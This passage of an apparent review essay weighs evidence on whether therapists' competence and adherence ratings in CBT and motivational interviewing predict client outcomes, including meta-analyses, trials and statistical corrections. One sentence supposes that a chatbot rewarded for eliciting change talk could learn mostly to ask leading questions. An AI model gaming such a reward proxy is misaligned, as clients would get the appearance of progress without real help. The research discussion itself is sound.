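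The studies within each review also disagree. Power and colleagues estimate that 78% of the variation among the competence results in their main analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The average of 0.17 therefore combines studies in which higher competence went with better outcomes, worse outcomes, or neither, and it may not describe any particular kind of therapy well.

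### Clients who share a therapist

Suppose that Anna scores about 50 out of 72 on the CTS-R with every client and Ben scores about 35. Anna's clients improve more because she is warm and remembers everything they tell her, not because of her technique. Across the two caseloads, higher ratings go with better outcomes. But within Anna's caseload, the clients she treated most skilfully may do no better than the others.

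An ordinary correlation mixes these two comparisons. It also overstates the amount of evidence, since 40 clients of two therapists provide much less information about therapists than 40 clients of 40 therapists. Multilevel models deal with both problems by giving each therapist a separate baseline. Power and colleagues call studies that use these models "hierarchical".

Whether to make this correction depends on the decision being made. A clinic choosing between Anna and Ben only needs to know whose clients do better. But a supervisor who plans to raise Ben's score by teaching him technique, or anyone who plans to train a chatbot on the score, needs to know whether better technique helps clients.

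For competence, the correlation in the hierarchical studies was 0.03. This is too little evidence to conclude that the 0.17 was an artefact of ignoring therapists. The estimate comes from seven samples with 517 clients in total, and its interval, −0.15 to 0.21, includes 0.17. These were also different studies, and they differed in more than their method of analysis. Three of the seven samples had controlled for the alliance between client and therapist, compared with four of the 32 in the main analysis, and Power and colleagues rated three of the seven at high risk of bias. Analysing the same clients both ways would be a better test.

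### Differences between disorders and therapies

The correlation between competence and outcome varied significantly with the problem the therapists were treating. Power and colleagues could test this only in the studies that analyzed clients as separate cases.

| Problem treated | Samples | Competence and outcome (r) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorders | 5 | 0.34 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
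| Depression | 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Mixed problems | 9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Trauma | 4 | 0.06 | −0.35 to 0.45 |
| Substance use | 4 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.14 |

The negative figure for substance use comes from four samples, and its interval includes zero and some small positive values, so it does not show that skilled addiction therapists make their clients worse. The comparison does support a weaker relation between competence and outcome for substance use than for anxiety or depression. Webb and colleagues also found larger correlations for competence in studies of depression.

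The correlation also varied by type of therapy. It was 0.37 for cognitive therapy, 0.21 for CBT, 0.01 for MI (in two samples) and −0.05 for emotion-focused therapy. These differences can't be separated from those in the table, because CBT researchers mostly treated anxiety and depression while emotion-focused therapists mostly treated trauma. Power and colleagues suspect that competence matters more in CBT because the therapist has to manage more numerous and complicated techniques while keeping up a good relationship. Another possible explanation is that the CTRS measures good therapy better in depression than elsewhere, because Beck's group wrote it for treating depression.

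The correlation between adherence and outcome did not differ significantly between disorders. It ranged from −0.11 for trauma to 0.11 for anxiety disorders, so it was weak for each disorder as well as on average. Advice to practitioners has also moved away from strict adherence. *Ten generic competences to improve outcomes* (2025), a review of research on CBT, recommends delivering the therapy competently rather than with rigid adherence.

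Power and colleagues emphasize that the correlation of 0.34 for anxiety corresponds to 11.6% of the variance in outcome, more than researchers have found for empathy or the alliance. This comparison is too generous because it sets the highest of five subgroup results, with an interval that starts at zero, against averages across all disorders.

Similar caution applies to integrity, the combination of adherence, competence and differentiation. Its correlation with outcome was 0.15 in the ordinary analyses and 0.23 in the hierarchical ones, both significant. Power and colleagues consider the second result noteworthy because it remained significant after the correction for therapists. But it comes from three samples with 405 clients and only 16 therapists, too few to estimate how much therapists differ, and its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.43. Most of the samples were of treatments for substance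 use, where competence on its own did worst. Integrity may really correlate more strongly with outcome than its components do, because it also penalises methods from other treatments, but some of the researchers who used the term never measured differentiation.

### Trials of therapy for depression and social anxiety

The best-known test used data from the US National Institute of Mental Health's depression trial. Shaw, Elkin and colleagues (1999), in *Therapist competence ratings in relation to clinical outcome in cognitive therapy*, examined the clients who had CBT at the trial's three sites, in 20 sessions over 16 weeks. Higher CTRS scores went with a greater reduction in depression after the researchers controlled for adherence and general qualities of the therapeutic relationship. The link was weaker and less consistent than they had expected, even though the scale was designed for this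 treatment and this disorder.

The therapist's ability to structure the treatment was the part of competence most closely related to outcome. If structure means agenda, pacing and homework, as in Vallis and colleagues' factor analysis, it covers fairly mundane parts of a session. Homework was only weakly related to the general factor in Goldberg and colleagues' data, so items that matter less for clients could dominate a total score.

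Other studies give this idea only partial support. In *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence*, competence was unrelated to outcome, but a link between structure and depressive symptoms came close to significance. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, pacing had the strongest relation to improvement of any item (0.65), while setting homework had one of the weakest (0.23). Choosing suitable strategies for change (0.59) and carrying them out well (0.56) were more strongly related to improvement than setting an agenda (0.35). Guided discovery (0.48) just missed significance. On this evidence, guided discovery and the application of techniques, the two items that Huang and colleagues left out of their chatbot's reward, may be among the more useful ones.

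The social anxiety study is also an outlier in how strongly competence was related to outcome. *Investigating the relationship between competence and patient outcome with CBT* (Branson, Shafran and Myles, 2015) reports that competence explained 48% of the variance in that study's outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. The raters used a scale written for that treatment, which may have helped. But the correlation is three times the highest that a fixed quality of the therapist would normally have with outcome. Although the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the patient, some of the relation probably comes from clients who responded well and so gave their therapists more opportunity to look competent.

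A study of 60 depressed patients by Strunk and colleagues (2010) is less open to that objection because it related competence to the symptom change that followed. Branson and colleagues describe it as one of the most robust in the field. Competence predicted how much symptoms improved from one session to the next early in treatment, and how depressed an evaluator judged the patients to be at the end. According to Ohio State University's *Therapist Competence Matters* (2010), the relation was stronger in patients who also had anxiety. This may be because any reasonable therapist can treat a straightforward case well, so skill makes more difference in complicated ones.

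Huppert and colleagues (2001) also detected no effect of competence on outcomes in a trial of CBT for panic disorder.

### Trainees and routine clinics

Trials usually exclude weak therapists, so ordinary services are a useful place to test whether ratings go with outcomes. Branson and colleagues followed 43 trainees on a year-long CBT course in England and the 1,247 patients they treated during the course and in the six months after it. Each trainee submitted three recordings, which experienced therapists marked on the CTS-R, and the patients completed questionnaires on anxiety and depression at every contact.

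The correlations between trainees' average scores and their patients' results ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, and none was significant. Multilevel models also showed no significant linear relation between scores and symptom change. These results don't really contradict the meta-analyses, which would predict a correlation near the middle of that range. With only 43 therapists, a correlation of that size could easily be nonsignificant.

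Branson and colleagues then compared the top tenth of therapists, who averaged about 48 out of 72, with the bottom tenth, who averaged about 29, well below the pass mark of 36. Of the top group's patients, 164 improved reliably in anxiety (by at least three points on the questionnaire, more than measurement error would explain), compared with 143 expected if the groups did equally well. Eighty showed no reliable change, compared with about 99 expected. Of the bottom group's patients, eight got reliably worse, compared with about four expected. The differences between groups were not significant for depression.

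Other researchers often cite this finding as evidence that competence matters at the extremes even if it makes no difference in the middle. They may be right, but the finding is fragile. The top tenth of 43 therapists is only about four people. The test treated their patients as independent, so one unusually effective therapist with a large caseload could account for much of the group's extra improvement. Branson and colleagues call that extra improvement significant in their summary, but in their detailed results it fell just short of significance. The trainees also chose which recordings to submit, and the researchers had no medical histories to check whether the groups treated similar patients.

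Bergvall and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied 29 qualified or nearly qualified therapists at two clinics in Stockholm, who treated 85 patients with depression or an anxiety disorder. Most patients had several diagnoses. The patients improved a great deal, by 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations depending on the measure, and two-thirds improved reliably on at least one symptom scale without getting worse on another. Some would presumably have recovered without treatment, but the study had no control group from which to estimate how many.

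Competence ratings were unrelated to how much patients improved. Adherence ratings were no more closely related to improvement, whether they came from observers, patients or therapists. Two of the adherence results were statistically significant, but the effects were only 0.03 standard deviations, too small for a patient to notice. Patients and therapists also didn't agree about what had happened in the therapy (intraclass correlation of −0.14).

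The study shows that a clinic can get good results without any visible link between its therapists' scores and their patients' progress, but it is much weaker evidence that no link exists. Six of the therapists recruited no patients, and the other 23 had fewer than four each on average. Bergvall and colleagues describe the study as underpowered. They also rated competence from a role-play with an actor, so the score doesn't measure how well a therapist treated any particular patient. The alliance didn't predict outcome in this sample either, though it does fairly dependably in larger ones.

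### The alliance and interpersonal skill

The alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Power and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the alliance accounted for 7.7% of the variance in outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. By the earlier calculation, the client with the better alliance has the better outcome in 59% of pairs of clients. The share of variance is 7.8% for the therapist's empathy, 5.7% for agreement on goals and 3.1% for positive regard, compared with 2.9% for competence.

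In CBT, the alliance's advantage over competence more or less disappears. A meta-analysis of 72 CBT studies, cited by Bergvall and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.20 between alliance and outcome, and Power and colleagues report 0.21 for competence in CBT. Some individual studies of the alliance also find no relation to outcome. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* found none between the alliance and the effect of CBT for depression, and suggests that the alliance may be necessary for change but not sufficient.

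Comparing competence ratings with alliance ratings isn't quite fair to competence ratings, because researchers often measure the alliance by asking the client. A client who feels better may well think more highly of the therapist, and *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes* notes that good outcomes may produce a strong alliance as well as result from one. An outside rater, or a model judge, can learn the client's opinion only from what the client says in the session.

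Competence ratings may predict outcomes partly because of the alliance. In Power and colleagues' main analysis, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.19 in the 28 samples where researchers had not controlled for the alliance and −0.01 in the four where they had. With so few samples in the second group, the difference was not significant, but Webb and colleagues had found a significant difference in the same direction. Skilled technique might help clients by strengthening the alliance, in which case controlling for the alliance removes a real benefit of competence. Alternatively, raters might hear a warm, cooperative conversation and give the therapist high marks for technique. Both explanations fit the correlations, but the second would make the ratings less useful for teaching technique.

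Anderson and colleagues measured interpersonal skill more directly. They showed therapists films of difficult clients, asked them to respond as they would in a session, and had observers rate the responses for qualities such as warmth and empathy. Therapists with higher ratings tended to have clients who improved more. Unlike ratings of real sessions, these ratings can't be raised by having an easy client, because every therapist responds to the same ones. Bergvall and colleagues' role-play also had this advantage, but its competence scores did not predict client outcomes. This may be because their sample was small, or because a therapist's reaction to a hostile or withdrawn client reveals more than a rating of how well they run a CBT session.

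## Motivational interviewing studies: from therapist speech to client behaviour

When session ratings don't predict outcomes, the therapist's technique may have had no effect on the client during the session, or it may have changed what the client said but not what the client did afterwards. MI researchers can distinguish these explanations better than most, because they code the client's speech as well as the therapist's.

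### The technical and relational hypotheses

Miller and Rose's technical hypothesis is that MI works through a causal chain. The therapist uses recommended techniques such as open questions, reflections and affirmations. The client responds with more change talk and less sustain talk, and later changes the behaviour. In the invented session with Dan, his account of going running when he wanted a beer is change talk, and his claim to have no willpower is sustain talk. The theory draws on older psychological work suggesting that people are persuaded by what they hear themselves argue, so the therapist tries to get the client to make the case for change.

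The relational hypothesis is that the therapist's empathy and "MI spirit" help clients directly. MI spirit is a rating of how far the therapist collaborates, draws out the client's own motives and respects the client's autonomy. An accepting atmosphere is supposed to make it safe for clients to think honestly about changing. Both hypotheses could be true.

Before MI existed, three supervisors ranked nine counsellors by the empathy they showed while delivering behaviour therapy to problem drinkers. The rankings correlated at 0.82 with clients' drinking six months later, accounting for two-thirds of the variance. All differences between therapists combined usually account for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes, so a result this large from nine counsellors warrants suspicion.

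A 1993 experiment tested the technical hypothesis by randomly assigning problem drinkers to receive feedback on their drinking in either a confrontational or an MI style, with the same counsellors delivering both. Clients in the MI group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance, the older name for sustain talk. Clients who resisted more also drank more, even two years later. But the amount of change talk didn't predict drinking, and later studies have mostly found the same.

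### The evidence for each link

*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies with 1,004 participants. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 primary studies with 3,025 participants and also tested the relational hypothesis. The original researchers supplied data for 34 of the 36 studies, so unpublished null results are less likely to be missing.

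| Link | 2014 (r) | 2018 (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended skills and change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Recommended skills and sustain talk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Discouraged behaviours and change talk | −0.17 | Not significant |
| Discouraged behaviours and sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Change talk and better outcome | 0.06 (not significant) | About 0 |
| Sustain talk and better outcome | −0.24 | −0.19 |
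| Balance of change and sustain talk, and better outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Empathy and better outcome | Not tested | 0.04 (not significant) |
| MI spirit and better outcome | Not tested | 0.04 (not significant) |

A positive correlation with outcome in this table means that clients did better. In the 2018 paper, the outcome results have the opposite signs because outcomes are scored as the amount of risky behaviour, such as drinking. The paper's figure of −0.04 for empathy therefore means very slightly less risky behaviour, though the difference from zero could easily be due to chance.

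Therapists' use of recommended skills has a correlation of 0.40 with sustain talk, whereas the theory predicts a negative correlation. Magill and colleagues suggest that this is because MI gets clients to explore both sides of their ambivalence. That may be true, but sustain talk is also correlated with worse outcomes (−0.19). Multiplying the two correlations gives about −0.08, so if these counts described a causal chain, therapists who used more MI techniques would slightly harm their clients. The effect through change talk wouldn't offset this harm, because change talk has no relation to outcome.

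*A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome* covered 19 studies with 2,614 participants. It found that clients of therapists rated higher for empathy and MI spirit voiced more change talk and also more sustain talk, and that these ratings were unrelated to outcomes.

### Why counts mislead

Much of the problem is that longer conversations contain more of every kind of statement. If a 20-minute session contains 20 recommended therapist statements, six client statements for change and four against, an hour of the same kind of conversation contains 60, 18 and 12. Across sessions that differed only in length, the number of recommended therapist statements would correlate perfectly with the amount of both change talk and sustain talk, even if every therapist were equally good. The sessions in the 2018 review lasted from 15 to 120 minutes.

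Talkative clients cause the same problem. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, randomly assigned 150 students to discuss their marijuana use with an interviewer either in person or by instant message. Interviewers in both groups used the same script. The spoken interviews contained significantly more words, but once the researchers controlled for how much people said, the two groups didn't differ significantly in overall change talk.

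Proportions remove the effect of session length. In the example, 60% of the client's statements about change favour it in both sessions. The 2018 review calculated the share of the therapist's coded MI behaviours that were recommended, and the share of the client's change and sustain talk that was change talk. The correlation between these two shares was 0.11, compared with 0.55 for raw counts. The client's share of change talk correlated at 0.16 with better outcomes. Both results were statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts.

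The review also tested the two main figures that MITI coders compute. The percentage of complex reflections correlated at only 0.05 with the client's share of change talk, and the ratio of reflections to questions correlated at 0.03, which was not significant. If a therapist went from one reflection per question to two, her MITI rating would rise from "fair" to "good", but this evidence suggests her clients would hardly talk any differently.

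Magill and colleagues don't think session length fully explains the relation between counts. They point to sequential studies, which look at what the client says immediately after each therapist statement and so don't depend on totals. In these studies, recommended techniques were more likely to lead to change talk than to sustain talk.

Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2021), in *Motivational Interviewing Technical and Relational Skills, Change Talk, and Alcohol Outcomes*, found a smaller difference. They coded 12,528 transitions from therapist to client in brief sessions with young Swiss men who drank heavily. Recommended techniques roughly tripled the odds that the client's next statement would be change talk (odds ratio 2.97), but they raised the odds of sustain talk almost as much (2.65). The alternative to both was a neutral remark, so the techniques mainly got the men to talk about their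 drinking.

Even when studies use proportions, clients who arrive eager to change can make both the conversation and the outcome look good. Therapists in trials also rarely confront or warn clients, so their proportions of recommended behaviour are probably all high, leaving little variation to correlate with anything.

### Multiplying the links

The two proportion results give a rough estimate of how closely a therapist's technique score should be related to the client's outcome. If technique is related to outcome only through the client's share of change talk, the overall correlation is the product of the two links:

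0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

With a correlation this small, the client whose therapist scored higher on technique would have the better outcome in 50.6% of pairs of clients. A study would need about 25,000 clients to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, roughly eight times the total in the studies that the 2018 review pooled.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Technique has no other route to outcome. If good technique also makes clients more likely to come back for another session, the true correlation could be larger.
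- The relations are straight lines, and the two averages apply to the same kinds of clients. They come from overlapping but different sets of studies.
- Coders classify client speech without error. Errors weaken both links, but if the reliability of the client's share of change talk were 0.8, correcting for it would only raise the product from 0.018 to 0.022.
- To read 0.02 as an effect of technique, one must also assume that both links are causal.

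Multiplying the upper ends of both confidence intervals (0.18 and 0.22) gives 0.04, so the effect along this route isn't large even allowing for imprecise estimates. However, Gaume and colleagues list four studies that tested both links in the same clients and found that change talk connected therapist skill to outcome. Their own study did not find this connection.

These results are consistent with MI being effective. Llanes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 119 studies in which MI did slightly better than alternative treatments (by 0.22 standard deviations). The chain calculation makes a different comparison, between therapists who all deliver MI. Still, if MI helps people and its recommended techniques have so little effect on how much it helps, something else probably accounts for most of the benefit. Magill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and name the alliance as a candidate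 for further study.

### Engagement without evidence of change

Some client reactions in the session are much more closely related to the therapist's manner. Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson (2005) analysed recordings of MI-trained clinicians working with real clients, and rated how far the clients cooperated, expressed emotion and disclosed personal information. According to Drug and Alcohol Findings' *How does motivational interviewing work?*, a British summary of the study, this engagement was strongly related to MI spirit and to general social skills, including empathy, warmth and seeming genuine, but unrelated to how often therapists used recommended or discouraged techniques.

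MI training tells therapists not to warn clients or offer advice and concern without permission. Surprisingly, when socially skilled therapists did these things anyway, their clients became more engaged. Drug and Alcohol Findings suggests that these therapists seemed more genuine because they said what they thought. A scale that subtracts points for every unrequested warning would penalise them for this frankness.

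This is a single study. The ratings of therapists and clients came from the same recordings, so a halo effect may explain some of the relation between them. Raters also had trouble agreeing on which therapists seemed genuine. Most importantly, the study didn't show whether engaged clients went on to drink less or use fewer drugs. Drug and Alcohol Findings notes that expressing emotion, one component of engagement, isn't always associated with better outcomes.

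So engagement and change talk have a similar weakness as signs of a successful session. Each can be strongly related to what the therapist does, yet be a poor predictor of the client's later behaviour. The 2018 review reported a correlation of 0.55 between things said in the same conversation, but a correlation of about zero involving what clients did weeks or months later. Someone grading a transcript can only see what was said in the conversation.

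Therapists can also elicit change talk simply by asking for it. In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, a sequential study of clients with substance use problems, the main therapist statements that led to change talk were questions and reflections about changing. Other recommended statements, coded separately, preceded it about as often as expected by chance (44 times, compared with 43 expected). A client who is asked what would be good about drinking less will usually name something, whether or not he intends to drink less. If developers rewarded a chatbot for eliciting change talk, it could learn to ask mostly questions of this kind.

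### Uniformly good therapists and reluctant clients

The null result for empathy and MI spirit could plausibly be due to how little therapists in the trials varied, which would leave the relational hypothesis intact. Trials train and monitor their therapists closely, and in the 2018 review mean scores were 4.3 out of 5 for empathy and 4.2 for MI spirit. Only two or three samples in each analysis had scores in the average range. If nearly every therapist is empathic, differences in empathy can't explain much about which clients improve. Magill and colleagues therefore recommend testing the relational hypothesis in ordinary services.

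The Swiss study gives some support to this view, because the researchers deliberately chose 18 physicians and psychologists with varied experience. When empathy was low, therapists who used more MI techniques had clients who voiced more sustain talk and drank more three months later. The effect was modest, since about 25 extra uses of MI techniques went with three extra sustain-talk statements, or about three-quarters of a drink more per week. When empathy was high, complex reflections went with less sustain talk and, indirectly, less drinking. The pattern was the same when the researchers used percentages instead of counts. Empathy may therefore affect whether MI techniques help or backfire, even if it has no direct relation to outcome.

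Mesters, van Keulen and colleagues (2022), in *Intervention Fidelity of Telephone Motivational Interviewing*, studied less expert counsellors, 16 students who phoned Dutch adults about exercise and diet. A higher percentage of MI-adherent statements was associated with more improvement in exercise and fruit consumption over 47 weeks, but higher ratings for MI spirit were associated with less improvement in vegetable consumption. The counsellors discussed fruit and vegetables in the same calls, so it is hard to see why a good conversation would help with one and hinder the other. The study compared several ratings with three outcomes, so some of these results are probably due to chance. Each participant also spoke to several counsellors, which makes it harder to link one counsellor's skill to the outcome.

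Another objection is that three-quarters of the samples in the 2018 review consisted of people who weren't seeking treatment, such as students whose college had sent them to counselling after an alcohol violation. Change talk might mean more from someone who came voluntarily. The correlation between the share of change talk and outcome was similar for people who were seeking treatment, but that comparison included only four samples of them, so it isn't conclusive.

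To test MI's ingredients, Morgenstern randomly assigned 139 problem drinkers who wanted treatment to full MI, to a version that kept the relational style but removed the techniques for steering clients towards change, or to no therapy. All three groups reduced their drinking by the same amount over eight weeks. This doesn't support the technical hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because full MI worked no better than no therapy and so there was no benefit for any ingredient to explain.

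### Commitment and the direction of the conversation

Total change talk may be the wrong thing to measure. Miller and Rose describe a three-year project by the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein, who rated how strongly clients expressed desire, ability, reasons, need and commitment to stop using drugs. Only the strength of commitment directly predicted behaviour, through its rise during the session. The client's words near the end were the best predictor of abstinence over the following year, so "I will quit" at that point may well predict abstinence better than ten earlier remarks about reasons to quit.

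More recent results are mixed. Llanes and colleagues found almost no relation between the strength of commitment language and marijuana use two months later (r = 0.03). This was a weak test because the interviewers deliberately didn't steer the students towards using less, and about a third of the students had never used marijuana. Magill, Figuereo and colleagues, in *Technical and relational process in MI sessions*, studied Hispanic and Latino adults who drank heavily. The share of change talk rose during their sessions, but the rise didn't predict less heavy drinking or fewer alcohol-related problems. In a separate set of 106 MI transcripts, the trend in change and sustain talk over the session correlated with outcome at 0.28, but the follow-up was only a week later.

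## Studies of timing, range and flexibility: why the correlations may be weak

A technique can help clients and still have almost no correlation with their outcomes. The correlation will be weak if raters measure the technique badly, if all the therapists in a study use it about equally well, or if good therapists use it most with the clients who are hardest to help. In each case, raising a therapist's score could do clients more good than the correlation suggests. But clients who are already getting better may make their therapists look good, in which case even the weak correlations are too high.

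### Unreliable ratings and similar therapists

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The standard correction is

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the outcome measure)

The earlier correction raised the pooled competence correlation from 0.17 to 0.19, but it allowed only for error in the ratings and used a fairly high reliability. Correcting for error in both measures, with the 1986 reliability of 0.59 for the CTRS and 0.85 for the outcome measure, raises 0.17 to about 0.24. The client with the higher-rated therapist would then have the better outcome in 58% of pairs instead of 55%.

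This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated to each other, which may not be true. A rater who hears a client say that she slept properly for the first time in months may rate the therapist more highly because of it. That mistake raises the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the increase.

The formula also has to use the right reliability, which is how well the rated session represents the whole treatment. Two raters can agree perfectly about session six even if it is a poor guide to the other fifteen. If one session had a reliability of only 0.3 as a measure of the whole treatment, a correlation of 0.17 would become 0.34. But the correction makes very little difference for adherence, where the correlation of 0.02 that Webb and colleagues found would become 0.03.

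A separate problem is that therapists in trials are similar to one another. Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996), in *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, used recordings from a trial in Minnesota with only four therapists. All had practised for at least eight years, spent 6 to 14 months training in cognitive therapy, and received supervision throughout. They didn't differ in adherence, competence or client outcomes. Because a trial like this has no bad therapists, it can't show whether good therapists get better results than bad ones.

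The correction for restricted range estimates what the correlation would be if therapists varied more:

corrected r = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of ratings in ordinary practice divided by the standard deviation in the study. If u is 1.5, a correlation of 0.17 becomes about 0.25. Applying both corrections gives about 0.35, or 12% of the variance in outcomes.

The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and the formula is valid only if the linear relation found among trial therapists also holds outside their range. If therapists below some minimum harmed their clients and everyone above it did equally well, a trial that excluded the bad therapists would show a correlation of zero. The correction would leave it at zero, although ordinary practice would show a clear relation.

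Power and colleagues suggest that ratings could matter more in routine care for this reason. The studies of routine care haven't found that, but they were too small to settle it. Branson and colleagues' trainees varied widely in competence, yet their scores did not correlate significantly with outcomes. In Bergvall and colleagues' Stockholm study, only 75% of therapists reached the pass mark, according to HCPLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*. Even if the true correlation were 0.25, a study of 43 therapists would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

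Power and colleagues tested whether studies that rated a larger share of each client's sessions reported stronger correlations, and found no significant pattern. Stronger correlations would be expected if unrepresentative sessions were the main problem. Measurement error and restricted range probably weaken the competence results, perhaps by a third or a half, but they explain the adherence results much less convincingly.

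### Clients who improve early

A client whose depression lifts in the second week may arrive at the third session with her homework done and plenty to say about it. Her therapist can then cover more of the manual, and a rater will hear a productive session. *Sudden gains and early response in routine outpatient psychotherapy* (Claus, Raulfs et al., 2026) describes early response as a reliable predictor of outcome whose causes remain unclear. If early improvement correlated at 0.3 with the session rating and at 0.6 with the final outcome, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.18 between rating and outcome, even if nothing the therapist did made any difference.

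In *Effects of Therapist Adherence and Competence on Patient Outcome*, Barber, Crits-Christoph and Luborsky (1996) studied 29 depressed patients who had 16 weekly sessions of a psychodynamic therapy. Patients who improved more before the third session had therapists who adhered more closely to the prescribed interpretative techniques in that session. If the researchers had compared the adherence rating only with total improvement, they might easily have taken the result as evidence that adherence helps.

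Early improvement did not predict how competently the therapists used those techniques. Competence did predict how much patients improved after the third session, even after the researchers controlled for initial severity, adherence and earlier improvement. Controlling for the alliance or for general therapeutic skill did not change the result. So in this small sample, reverse causation affected adherence, while the link between competence and later improvement held up under a fairly demanding test.

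Most research on ratings hasn't used a test like this. When a study had rated several points in the therapy, Power and colleagues used the rating closest to the end. This is a poor way to find out whether ratings predict change, because depressed clients make much of their improvement early. Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999), in *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change*, found that patients in the Minnesota trial had made 81% of their average improvement by weeks seven to nine of a 12-week treatment, so a rating from week 11 correlates mainly with improvement that has already happened.

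Feeley and colleagues avoided this by rating the second session of 25 patients, who also filled in a depression questionnaire before every session. The ratings separated "concrete" cognitive therapy techniques, such as setting an agenda and following it, from "abstract" ones, such as general discussion of how the therapy works. Pairs of psychology undergraduates with 30 hours of training rated the sessions without knowing which session they were hearing or how the patient had fared.

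| Rating at session 2 | Correlation with later improvement |
|---|---|
| Concrete techniques | 0.39 |
| Abstract techniques | 0.06 |
| Facilitative conditions (such as warmth and empathy) | −0.07 |
| Alliance | −0.27 |

Only the correlation for concrete techniques was significant. DeRubeis and Feeley had found the same pattern in an earlier sample in 1990, so the researchers had predicted it. They also rated later sessions, and improvement up to that point did not predict how many concrete techniques the therapist used. Improvement did come close to predicting a better alliance in weeks seven to nine, which suggests that the alliance may be partly a result of improvement.

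Poor reliability doesn't explain the null results for the other ratings. Raters agreed less on abstract techniques than on concrete ones (0.60 against 0.75), but correcting for this would only raise the correlation from 0.06 to 0.08. The positive result is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.68 in 25 patients. The test was also one-tailed, so it could detect only a benefit.

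Strunk and colleagues found that competence predicted improvement by the next session, which supports the same order of events for a broader measure of skill. By contrast, *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, a study of CBT for depression, found that adherence in the first five weeks was unrelated to later improvement (r = −0.05), and that earlier improvement was unrelated to later adherence. But the editorial *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* notes that therapists in this study reported their own adherence on a single item. This is weak evidence about what the therapists actually did, because clinicians' accounts of their own MI sessions match coders' ratings poorly.

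Rating a session before measuring the change rules out reverse causation, but Feeley and colleagues acknowledge that some characteristic of the patients could explain both the technique and the recovery. Motivation is an obvious candidate, since Imel and colleagues found that it predicted ratings.

### Moderate adherence

An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits. If clients improve by 5 points when adherence is low, 10 when it is moderate and 5 when it is high, the correlation is zero, even though adherence makes a large difference.

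Barber, Gallop and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of Therapist Adherence, Therapist Competence, and Alliance in Predicting Outcome*, tested for a curve of this kind among 95 people who received individual counselling for cocaine dependence. They found it only in clients whose alliance with the counsellor was weaker early in treatment. Those clients did best with moderate adherence and worse with high or low adherence. When the early alliance was strong, it hardly mattered how closely the counsellor followed the model.

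Trust may explain this result. A client who trusts her counsellor may tolerate a clumsy exercise or the lack of a useful one. If she doubts the counsellor, she may need some evidence of a plan, but may leave if the counsellor seems to care more about the plan than about her. The researchers had predicted a curve, which makes the result more credible than if they had found it by searching through the data.

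However, it comes from a single sample, and drug counselling differs a good deal from CBT for depression. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* found no interaction between alliance and adherence, although its self-reported measure might well have missed one.

The correlation would also be weak if more skill made no difference above a minimum level. Feeley and colleagues suggest this could explain their null result on warmth and empathy, since all four therapists may have had enough of both. The better and worse results at the extremes of Branson and colleagues' sample, if real, would also fit a curved relationship.

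Most adherence scales give more points for more of a technique, so they cannot record that a therapist used it too much. If moderate adherence is best for clients with a weak alliance, training therapists towards the top of such a scale would at first improve their work with these clients and then make it worse.

### Technique matched to need

In the 1990s the psychologist William Stiles and his colleagues argued that correlations between technique and outcome are misleading even when researchers measure both perfectly. Therapists are responsive, meaning they adjust what they do to how the client is getting on. Some clients grasp an idea at once, while others need weeks of work on it. If therapists use a technique more with clients who need more of it, the clients who receive the most of it will include those who are hardest to help.

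Suppose each unit of a technique adds one point to a client's improvement, and a therapist uses more of it with harder cases, but not enough for them to improve as much as easier ones.

| Invented client | Improvement without the technique | Units of technique given | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Difficult | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The technique helps all three clients, and it helps the difficult one most. Yet the correlation between technique and improvement is −1, so a researcher who saw only the last two columns would advise the therapist to stop using the technique.

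Clinics can produce the same pattern by how they assign patients. Ohio State University's account of the Strunk study suggests that patients with anxiety or early-onset depression should go to the highest-rated therapists. A clinic that followed this advice would give its hardest cases to its best therapists, which would weaken the correlation between competence and outcome there.

Responsiveness explains weak results for adherence better than weak results for competence. When a therapist moves on because a client needs no more persuading, the adherence score may fall, but a rater who notices the reason should still give a good competence score. This fits the somewhat stronger results for competence in adult therapy.

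Owen and Hilsenroth (2014), in *Treatment Adherence*, looked for a sign of responsiveness in how much therapists' use of techniques varied from session to session. They studied 70 clients who received psychodynamic therapy from 28 trainees at a university clinic. Raters scored each client's third session, ninth session and a session near the end for typical psychodynamic techniques. The researchers fitted a line through each client's three scores and measured how far the scores scattered around it.

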